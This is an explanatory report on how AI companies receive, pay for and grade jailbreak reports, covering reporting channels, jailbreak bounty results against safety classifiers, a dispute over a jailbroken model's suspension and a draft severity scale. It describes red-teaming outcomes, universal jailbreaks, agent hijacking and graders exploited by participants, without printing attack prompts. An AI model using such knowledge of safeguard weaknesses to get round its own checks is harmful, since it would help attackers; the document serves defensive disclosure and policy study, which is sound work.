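Among companies that explained why they excluded AI flaws of any kind, eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they couldn't patch them. In its late 2024 review of its AI bounty, Google gave one of the fullest explanations for excluding jailbreaks specifically.

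Google argued that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. This reasoning suits a security bounty, where a report normally describes what an attacker could do to a customer. But in a jailbreak the customer is the attacker, and the victims may be people who have never used the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Google accepts that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects". Its argument is reasonable when a jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear at the user, but not when it helps the user attack a hospital.

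Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce. Google's staff sometimes can't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a video. Closely related models answer differently, and further training can make a flaw disappear and come back. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred tries.

Many jailbreaks work far more often than that, though, and a company can set a minimum rate. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attackers hijacking a user's AI agent if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that succeeds half the time will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so staff can check it quickly. The invented researcher's jailbreak, which worked in 14 of 20 attempts for her and 11 of 20 for the company, would have met that minimum. Companies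 can also try harder to reproduce a result when the case matters to them. After the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic got every model it tested to repeat the exploit demonstration from the report.

A minimum success rate excludes attacks that are unreliable but dangerous. An attack that hijacks one agent in five falls well short of OpenAI's threshold, yet a criminal who sent it to 10,000 people could expect about 2,000 victims. A company that uses such a threshold to decide which reports to pay for should still read the ones that fall below it.

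OpenAI has long argued that its staff can't fix jailbreaks directly. When its bounty opened in 2023, TechTarget quoted it as saying that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and the same words were on the bounty page in July 2024. Google made a similar point, that a model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks. Both companies are probably right that they can't remove every jailbreak from a model, but they may still be able to do something about a particular one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who aren't neutral because they want the system reformed, write that companies can usually implement a fix once they know about a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

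OpenAI's figures partly support them. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a company can greatly reduce a weakness it can't remove. It doesn't show that OpenAI could have quickly fixed the problem described in any single report, because OpenAI chose the tests and the improvement came from new ways of training a new model.

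Google has also said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", a claim that Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. Even if Google is right, slow repairs are a poor reason to refuse reports, because the people doing the long-term work need examples. OpenAI said the purpose of its separate form for model issues was to let its researchers use the reports to improve the model. A company can also acknowledge a report within three days even if it takes a year to deal with it.

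The most practical objection to accepting jailbreak reports is that Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it finds it hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. This is a good reason to exclude jailbreaks from that kind of bounty, but not from an unpaid channel, where nobody loses money if two people report the same weakness.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another motive, though companies don't state it. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could help people who later sue the company, which gives it an incentive not to acknowledge a report. As evidence that companies worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, which the company later retreated from. This suggests that OpenAI was concerned about lawsuits, but not that any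 company has ignored a report because of them.

### One jailbreak at six companies

Suppose the hypothetical researcher finds that her jailbreak, which unlocks help only with cyberattacks, works on models from six companies. She wants to report it to all of them.

At OpenAI she would probably start with the Safety Bug Bounty, which the company opened in March 2026 for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so she would improve her chances by suggesting a remedy. A private programme pays for universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI (2026) limits it to biological risks. The higher rewards in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) are for security flaws in OpenAI's software. Otherwise she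 could use the form for model issues that the company recommended on its bounty page in 2024, if it still exists. OpenAI's announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty doesn't give a deadline for replies.

Where a researcher can report a jailbreak to Anthropic depends on the model. If the jailbreak works on Claude Fable 5, she can submit it to Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic opened it to everyone because the US government had just acted against the model. For biological questions, Anthropic has a programme that researchers must apply to join.

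She would find two different email addresses for reporting a cyber jailbreak of any other Claude model. In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks and asks people to send them to a mailbox called "modelbugbounty". Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), still online in June 2026, gives "usersafety" instead, as does the company's list of voluntary commitments. She should write to both. Anthropic's security.txt file lists neither address, only the company's security form and disclosure policy. An old link might take her to a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May.

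Anthropic promises in both its bounty and disclosure policies to acknowledge a submission within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. It's unclear whether either promise covers an emailed jailbreak, because the bounty is for flaws in infrastructure and code, and the disclosure policy excludes "adversarial testing of our models". Researchers face this problem at other companies too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that safe harbours may not apply if the company has excluded jailbreaks from its security channels. A researcher with a jailbreak to report should ask Anthropic for written confirmation before relying on its safe harbour.

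Google comes closest to offering a feedback button as the only way to report a problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools in Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Users can also submit a legal form, but they have to explain why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google warns that submitting the form doesn't guarantee action. Neither tool gives the researcher a way to describe the jailbreak, so she could report 14 bad answers but not explain what they had in common.

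In 2024 Google encouraged people to send detailed reports through its Bug Hunters programme before using the feedback buttons. A researcher could try the programme, though a jailbreak would be out of scope. If Google questioned her testing, she could cite the exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes in its rules on prohibited uses of generative AI.

Meta gives her fewer options. Piao, Li and Woods quote its objection that some AI flaws "cannot consistently be reproduced", and neither they nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another way to report jailbreaks. Microsoft looks more promising. By August 2025 it had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the sample, and it publishes a separate table for grading AI flaws. Its bounty program excluded jailbreaks in July 2024, according to Transformer, so she should check whether the current table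 covers them before writing a full report.

xAI says more clearly than Anthropic where to report a jailbreak. In its security.txt file, it asks people to send jailbreaks and prompt injections to a mailbox called "safety", and security flaws to HackerOne. The file gives no reply time, and the February 2026 version expired in June, so it is worth checking for a newer one. In *Trust & Safety*, xAI promises to take every report seriously, but Barton-Cooper's report to the same mailbox got only an automated response. Still, in its June 2026 risk framework, xAI (2026) lists vulnerability to jailbreaks among the model behaviours it evaluates and tries to mitigate.

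| Company | Where her cyber jailbreak goes | Promised reply | Is a feedback button the only route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Form for model issues, or the Safety Bug Bounty if it fits the exception | None in the bounty's announcement | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks | Check the programme's rules | No |
| Anthropic, other models | Email to "modelbugbounty" and "usersafety" | Three business days for security reports; unclear for jailbreaks | No |
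| Google | Thumbs-down button or legal form; out of scope for the bounty | None | Nearly |
| Meta | Out of scope for the bounty; no other route identified | None identified | Unclear |
| Microsoft | AI bounty, if its current rules cover jailbreaks | Check the current rules | Unclear for jailbreaks |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Email to "safety" | No time stated | No |

A named mailbox is better than a button because the person reporting can attach transcripts, explain the pattern and keep proof of what they sent and when. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings, and most researchers don't have such contacts.

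### How to judge a channel

A researcher can check most of this before she sends anything sensitive.

1. Find out whose model it is. Many products run on another company's model, and the company selling the product may be unable to change it. Piao, Li and Woods want these companies to forward reports or say which AI services they use. Until they do, report to both companies if you can identify the developer.
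2. Decide what damage the flaw does. If it exposes data or lets someone act without permission, use the security bounty, even if the attack starts with a jailbreak.
3. If it only produces prohibited answers, search the policy for "jailbreak", "model" and "content", and read past the exclusion, because the alternative address often comes right after it. If the policy doesn't mention AI, ask the security contact where to send the report.
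4. Check whether the reply time and safe harbour apply to that address or only to security reports. Read any confidentiality terms before accepting them.
5. Make sure you can include transcripts, the success rate and a description of the weakness. If there is only a feedback button, use it and take a screenshot, but keep looking for an address that a person monitors.
6. Save a dated copy of the policy and send the report. If no person has replied by the promised date, or within about three business days where the company gives none, try its other addresses. After that, try CERT/CC, which also receives AI reports through an open-source tool called FLARE-AI.

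## Paying outsiders to find jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary bug bounties but pay for some of them through separate programmes. To win a full prize, a researcher generally needs a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to every question on the company's list, and the questions are nearly always about biological or chemical weapons. The largest prize is $50,000. A jailbreak that works on most of the questions may earn a smaller reward or nothing.

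### How a jailbreak bounty works

Unlike an ordinary bug bounty, a jailbreak bounty resembles an exam, because the company sets the questions and the pass mark in advance.

The company first chooses who can take part. In *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked applicants for their track record and a 150-word plan, and invited only people it had vetted. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to the target, which may be a released model or unreleased safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants can use a free copy of the company's most advanced model, with the same classifiers as the public version.

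Participants then try to get the model to answer the questions, and the company decides which answers are harmful enough to count. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this in its first bounty for universal jailbreaks. The company had models without safeguards answer each question and turned their answers into a checklist of key details. Another AI model counted how many of those details a participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it had at least half as many as the unprotected models' answers had on average. For most of the programme, participants could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed and try once more.

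Some bounties pay more for each additional question that a participant gets the model to answer, while others mainly reward the first person to get answers to all of them. The company can then use the winning attacks to improve its safeguards. Anthropic also runs its monitoring systems on the bounty traffic to test whether they detect people who get past its classifiers, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

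### Anthropic's bounties since 2024

Anthropic already had an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models when it published *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* in August 2024. The new programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers that the company hadn't yet released.

About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. These participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because the rewards depended on how many questions a jailbreak answered. (Almost $3,000 of this was for filling in surveys.)

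The classifiers in that test also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. No company could sell a product that refused so much, so the result mainly showed that a very cautious system could resist jailbreaks.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a system trained to block questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the research, reports that the system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got it to answer all eight test questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, but it paid all four participants, for a total of $55,000.

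Anthropic reports that 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours. But 339 is also the number who passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out people who tried it and failed.

*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a short programme, ending on 18 May, for which Anthropic raised the top reward to $25,000. On 22 May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums.

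*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four successive versions of the classifiers. The oldest version protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the May 2025 bounty, so its results may come from that programme. The paper defines a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

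| System | Published effort | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Answers checked together with the requests | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 queries | 5 | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
| Version meant for everyday use | Over 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None |

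By March 2026 Anthropic had a permanent programme that paid up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. It covers only biological threats. Anthropic pays more for jailbreaks that produce more detailed and accurate answers, and a partial success can earn something, but Anthropic alone decides whether to pay and how much.

For cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which anyone can submit, Anthropic has announced no reward.

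### OpenAI's biology bounties and its Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI began later, with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), and has covered only biological and chemical risks. It ran separate rounds for successive models, including GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026), until it made the bounty a permanent private programme in July 2026.

| Announced | Model | Questions | Full prize | Second prize, for using several prompts |
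|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | None listed |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | Not announced | $50,000 | None listed |

The full prize requires a single prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a fresh chat. In the first three rounds, OpenAI offered it only to the first person to succeed, a condition it left out of the July 2026 announcement. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial wins, at its discretion.

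OpenAI didn't say in any later announcement how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it doubled the prize because nobody was winning, because too few people were trying or for some other reason.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 pays for reports of hijacked AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. It leaves jailbreaks to OpenAI's private programmes, so it doesn't fill the gap for other subjects. Its maximum reward is $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn, compared with $100,000 in the company's security bounty at the time.

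### What the $172,000 is for

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced higher rewards in its security bounty, which covers flaws in its software. Help Net Security reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Before bonuses, OpenAI now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or its developer platform, and still pays up to $100,000 for exceptional findings.

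The rest of the $172,000 comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. A third bonus depends on the researcher's record with the programme. To reach OpenAI's example of $171,925, that multiplier must also be 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

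Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* stresses that the $172,000 figure is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid. A newcomer with an excellent report on an older feature would get at most $115,000.

The announced increase does not apply to jailbreaks that only produce prohibited answers. OpenAI's highest announced reward for such a jailbreak is still the $50,000 for biology.

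### What the same effort earns

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that a skilled person would need about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak. Its top reward was then $26,000, so it calculated that a winner could earn $520 an hour. The 50-hour estimate matches the average for the four people who passed every question in the public challenge. The fastest of them took about 33 hours.

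The table uses the same 50 hours for other findings. This is a simplification, since a software flaw can take anywhere from an afternoon to several months to find, and newer safeguards may take longer to break.

| What 50 hours of work produces | Payment | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account, before the November increase | $6,500 | $130 |
| The same flaw after the increase, with bonuses | $51,577 | $1,032 |
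| A universal biology jailbreak at OpenAI | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| A universal biology jailbreak at Anthropic | Up to $35,000 | Up to $700 |
| A reliable way to hijack an OpenAI agent | Up to $7,500 | Up to $150 |
| A biology jailbreak that answers most of OpenAI's questions | At OpenAI's discretion | Possibly $0 |
| A universal cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | No reward announced | $0 |

A jailbreak that works on all of OpenAI's questions now pays about as much as a serious software flaw, at least in OpenAI's own example. People looking for a way to take over accounts often find smaller flaws, and a security bounty pays for many of those too. Researchers found 14 flaws within a day when OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). By contrast, a researcher whose jailbreak fails on OpenAI's last question has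 no right to any payment, although an attacker might find the other answers useful.

Average earnings in Anthropic's bounties were far below $520 an hour. In the public challenge, $55,000 spread over 3,700 hours comes to about $15 an hour. In the first bounty, participants averaged about $20 an hour, even though Anthropic paid for partial success. Both figures are rough because Anthropic estimated the hours, and they leave out what participants learned and perhaps enjoyed. But someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would give up $5,000 by spending 50 hours on OpenAI's bounty. If only a full win paid, she would need at least a 10% chance of winning $50,000 to break even.

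The researcher in the invented case would do worse, because neither company has announced a reward for a jailbreak that unlocks help only with cyberattacks.

A company has some reason to pay mainly for complete success. It most needs to know about jailbreaks that would help someone through every step of building a weapon, and large rewards for partial answers could encourage people to stop early. Sharma and colleagues saw signs of this. Their participants were paid as soon as their answers reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve them. Payments that rise with quality address both problems better than a single prize.

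Criminals may also compete for the same jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that its bounty could fail if universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere, and planned to watch black markets and consider higher rewards. It didn't publish black-market prices, so outsiders can't check whether $35,000 is enough.

### What it means when nobody wins

A bounty can end without a winner because the company's safeguards are strong, or because the company attracted too few capable attackers, chose too narrow a target or set too strict a test. Anthropic has published enough detail to examine all four possibilities.

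There is good evidence that Anthropic's classifiers make jailbreaks harder. When the company tested 10,000 machine-generated attacks, 86% succeeded against a model without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% when they were on. People also needed many hours to find universal jailbreaks for the later systems, and for some systems they found none.

An undiscovered jailbreak may still exist after a run without a winner. Suppose each hour of skilled work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If 1,700 hours produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 570 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. A well-funded group could easily spend that long, and the public collectively spends far more time using a popular chatbot.

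Who takes part in a bounty matters at least as much as how many hours they spend on it. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is the clearest published case of a bounty without a winner giving false reassurance, because a company that looked only at the bounty results would have concluded that the system had withstood the attacks.

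The target can also be too narrow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered one desktop app and required a single prompt that got every question answered, whereas a criminal could use a different jailbreak for each question. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by combining each participant's reports. Even then, the most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's on only six of the ten questions. That is reassuring about what one person's jailbreaks can do, but the check didn't cover criminals who share jailbreaks with each other.

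One report in the same bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the team traced the result to a mistake in the setup. The mistake let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifier. But an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed, and Anthropic accepted in its later safeguards report that jailbreaks caused by such mistakes are legitimate vulnerabilities.

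The pass mark affected the results too. In the public challenge, it ranged from 42% to 91% of the average score for an unprotected model and was above 50% for seven of the eight questions. The choice of questions can matter just as much. In the first bounty, four reports passed the hardest question and more than 30 passed the easiest, so a single difficult question could prevent anyone from winning.

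But the marking was sometimes too generous. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first bounty mostly exploited the checklist, scoring points with answers that gave less practical help than an unprotected model's. The definition of a "universal" jailbreak also changed between results. Cunningham and colleagues report universal jailbreaks for the first two systems in their table that reached half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They report none for the last two systems, but there they count only jailbreaks that reached similar detail to an unprotected model's answers, so the lack of winners is partly due to the stricter definition.

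For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare how often participants found high-risk jailbreaks. The rate fell from about 19 per million queries in the oldest system to 9 in the next, but the second figure is based on only two jailbreaks in 226,000 queries. At the old rate, that many queries would have produced about four jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The newer system may well be better, but we can't conclude that from this comparison.

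Without published results, readers can't analyse OpenAI's biology bounties even to this extent. Anyone assessing a claim that nobody has won a bounty needs to know the number of active participants, the hours they spent, the pass mark and the best partial result.

### The burden of bad reports

Companies have a practical reason to limit who can take part, because someone has to check every report and AI has made plausible but worthless reports much easier to produce. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty because they were getting so many unreliable reports, many written with AI, according to Clubic.

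Others who handle software flaws describe the same problem. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, held an online forum in July for which more than 700 people registered. Participants reported sharply higher workloads, with submissions that included duplicates, false alarms and flaws that AI tools had made up. Many found the workload hard to sustain, and automation had helped only to a limited extent. Stig Palmquist, who works on security for open-source Perl software, said long AI-written reports also make genuine findings harder to assess.

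This evidence concerns software flaws and comes from people who chose to attend a forum about AI-assisted reports. Not everyone there was alarmed. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that the catalogue of flaws is growing partly because more organisations are finding and documenting them, and that only a small fraction need urgent action.

Jailbreak reports are likely to cause some of the same problems. Staff may have to repeat an attack many times to confirm it, and may need a biologist to tell whether an alarming answer is correct. Anthropic selected the participants in the first bounty, but Sharma and colleagues still set aside 28 reports as not applicable. Anthropic said it kept the May 2025 programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback.

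A jailbreak bounty with fixed questions is easier to automate than an open-ended software bounty, because the grader only has to check whether the jailbreak works, however well the report is written. Anthropic used automatic grading in a public challenge that drew more than 300,000 chats in a week. The grader mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. People still need to review the cases that decide a prize, but they don't have to read every submission.

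The volume of reports is therefore a better reason to require evidence than to exclude whole subjects. OpenAI's security bounty now pays 15% more for a reliable demonstration of a flaw, which encourages better reports without turning newcomers away. A company could do the same for cyber jailbreaks by publishing a set of test questions and reviewing only submissions that pass a minimum number of them. Until a company does this, reporters can keep their descriptions short so that jailbreaks are quicker to check.

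## Deciding how serious a reported jailbreak is

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak was, and a model that had been on the market for three days went offline worldwide for almost three weeks. They had no agreed scale for comparing their views. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, published another in November. A jailbreak scores highly on both only if it gives attackers something they couldn't already get elsewhere. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the company with the weakest safeguards may lower the scores of everyone else's jailbreaks.

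### The Claude Fable 5 case

Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for those partners.

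The table combines the hour-by-hour account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with Anthropic's own dates. Times are US Eastern.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
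| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, about 5:20 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with an additional classifier |

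The order's ban on foreign nationals covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reportedly took its findings to the company before speaking to the government, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. Anthropic's side complained that the government hadn't explained the threat when it set the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts may be true, since a company that considers a finding minor can refuse to withdraw a model without knowing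 exactly what officials are worried about.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one instance, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

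Anthropic had given a less detailed account on the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and didn't mention exploit code. Anthropic also complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though the company had read a report that it believed was behind the order.

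The exploit code is the hardest part to dismiss as routine. In its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, Anthropic classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use" and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. Defenders also write exploit code to check that a patch works, so the demonstration may have been harmless, but it was closer to what Anthropic wanted to block than the flaw-finding was.

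Officials reasoned differently. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they hadn't reached Mythos's level. On this view, which model the researchers had jailbroken mattered more than what they got it to produce. Another source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

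The best independent assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents, and that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes her argument that nobody could remove the model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic gave her the report, but she said it wasn't paying her.

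| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak only produced routine defensive work | Anthropic | Moussouris read the report and agreed |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | Anthropic named the models but gave no prompts or success rates |
| A Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources, in the news outlet Semafor | Nothing, because the basis for the suspicion is unclear |
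| Anthropic refused to withdraw the model | Sacks | An official told Axios the same |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time | Anthropic | A government body tested the safeguards, but Anthropic gives only its general opinion |

That body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an analysis of the episode in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also claims that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include that claim. Even second-hand, praise from the department that issued the order is some evidence that the safeguards are strong. But Anthropic published it as part of a settlement that, according to CyberScoop, followed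 weeks of negotiation.

The evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak produced. If a model as small as Haiku couldn't repeat the demonstration, Amazon or the government could easily have shown that. It's less clear what the same technique might have produced with more work, because Moussouris's reading and Anthropic's comparison both cover only the results in one report. In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also considers the jailbreak minor at most, but admits it knows very little about the details.

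Broader tests of Fable 5 don't settle the matter either, because testers count different things. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on two Anthropic models and counted 702 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5. He concluded that even the most tested models "remain reliably breakable". But he counted answers whether or not they gave an attacker anything new, so his total doesn't measure how much danger they added. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Adam Gleave co-founded, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models and found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal only if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as cybersecurity, so a narrower jailbreak could still do serious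 damage.

### How Anthropic's draft scale works

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had begun developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

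To grade a jailbreak, Anthropic proposes these steps:

1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as vulnerability scanners and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. If the gain is zero, stop. The jailbreak is CJS-0.
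2. Score the breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack the jailbreak works for. A jailbreak that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. Score the ease of weaponisation, meaning how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Someone who already has the instructions is the starting point for this score.
4. Score the discoverability, meaning how easily an attacker could get those instructions. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.
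5. Add the four scores to get a provisional level.
6. Raise the level if the total understates the danger. Nobody may lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to protect. Or it may combine with other unfixed jailbreaks into something worse than any of them alone.

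The first score depends partly on the quality of the results and on speed. If a jailbreak makes a model list a hundred supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker gains less because they need an expert to identify those three. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that a technique can be severe because it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. A jailbreak therefore doesn't score zero merely because a skilled team could eventually have done the same work without it.

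Mitchell also gives two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a textbook SQL injection, a technique for slipping commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach the technique.

The researcher in the invented case had a jailbreak that worked for most cyberattack requests in 14 of 20 attempts. Its breadth and ease of weaponisation would both be high, since it covers most requests and an attacker would usually succeed on the first or second try. Its discoverability would be low while she kept it to herself. But its severity level depends most on the model. If the chatbot is no better at hacking than its free competitors, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. On a model as capable as Mythos 5, the same jailbreak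 could be rated high or critical.

Anthropic is vague about what it must do at each severity level. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are already using to severely damage a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It hasn't set deadlines for the lower levels, so a reporter whose finding is rated CJS-2 can't tell from the rating when the company will act.

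A jailbreak gets a lower discoverability score if the researcher who found it keeps it confidential, as companies ask, than if she publishes it. The difference is accurate, because publication makes a jailbreak more dangerous even though the model stays the same. But a company that always handled reports in order of score, highest first, would make its most cooperative reporters wait longest.

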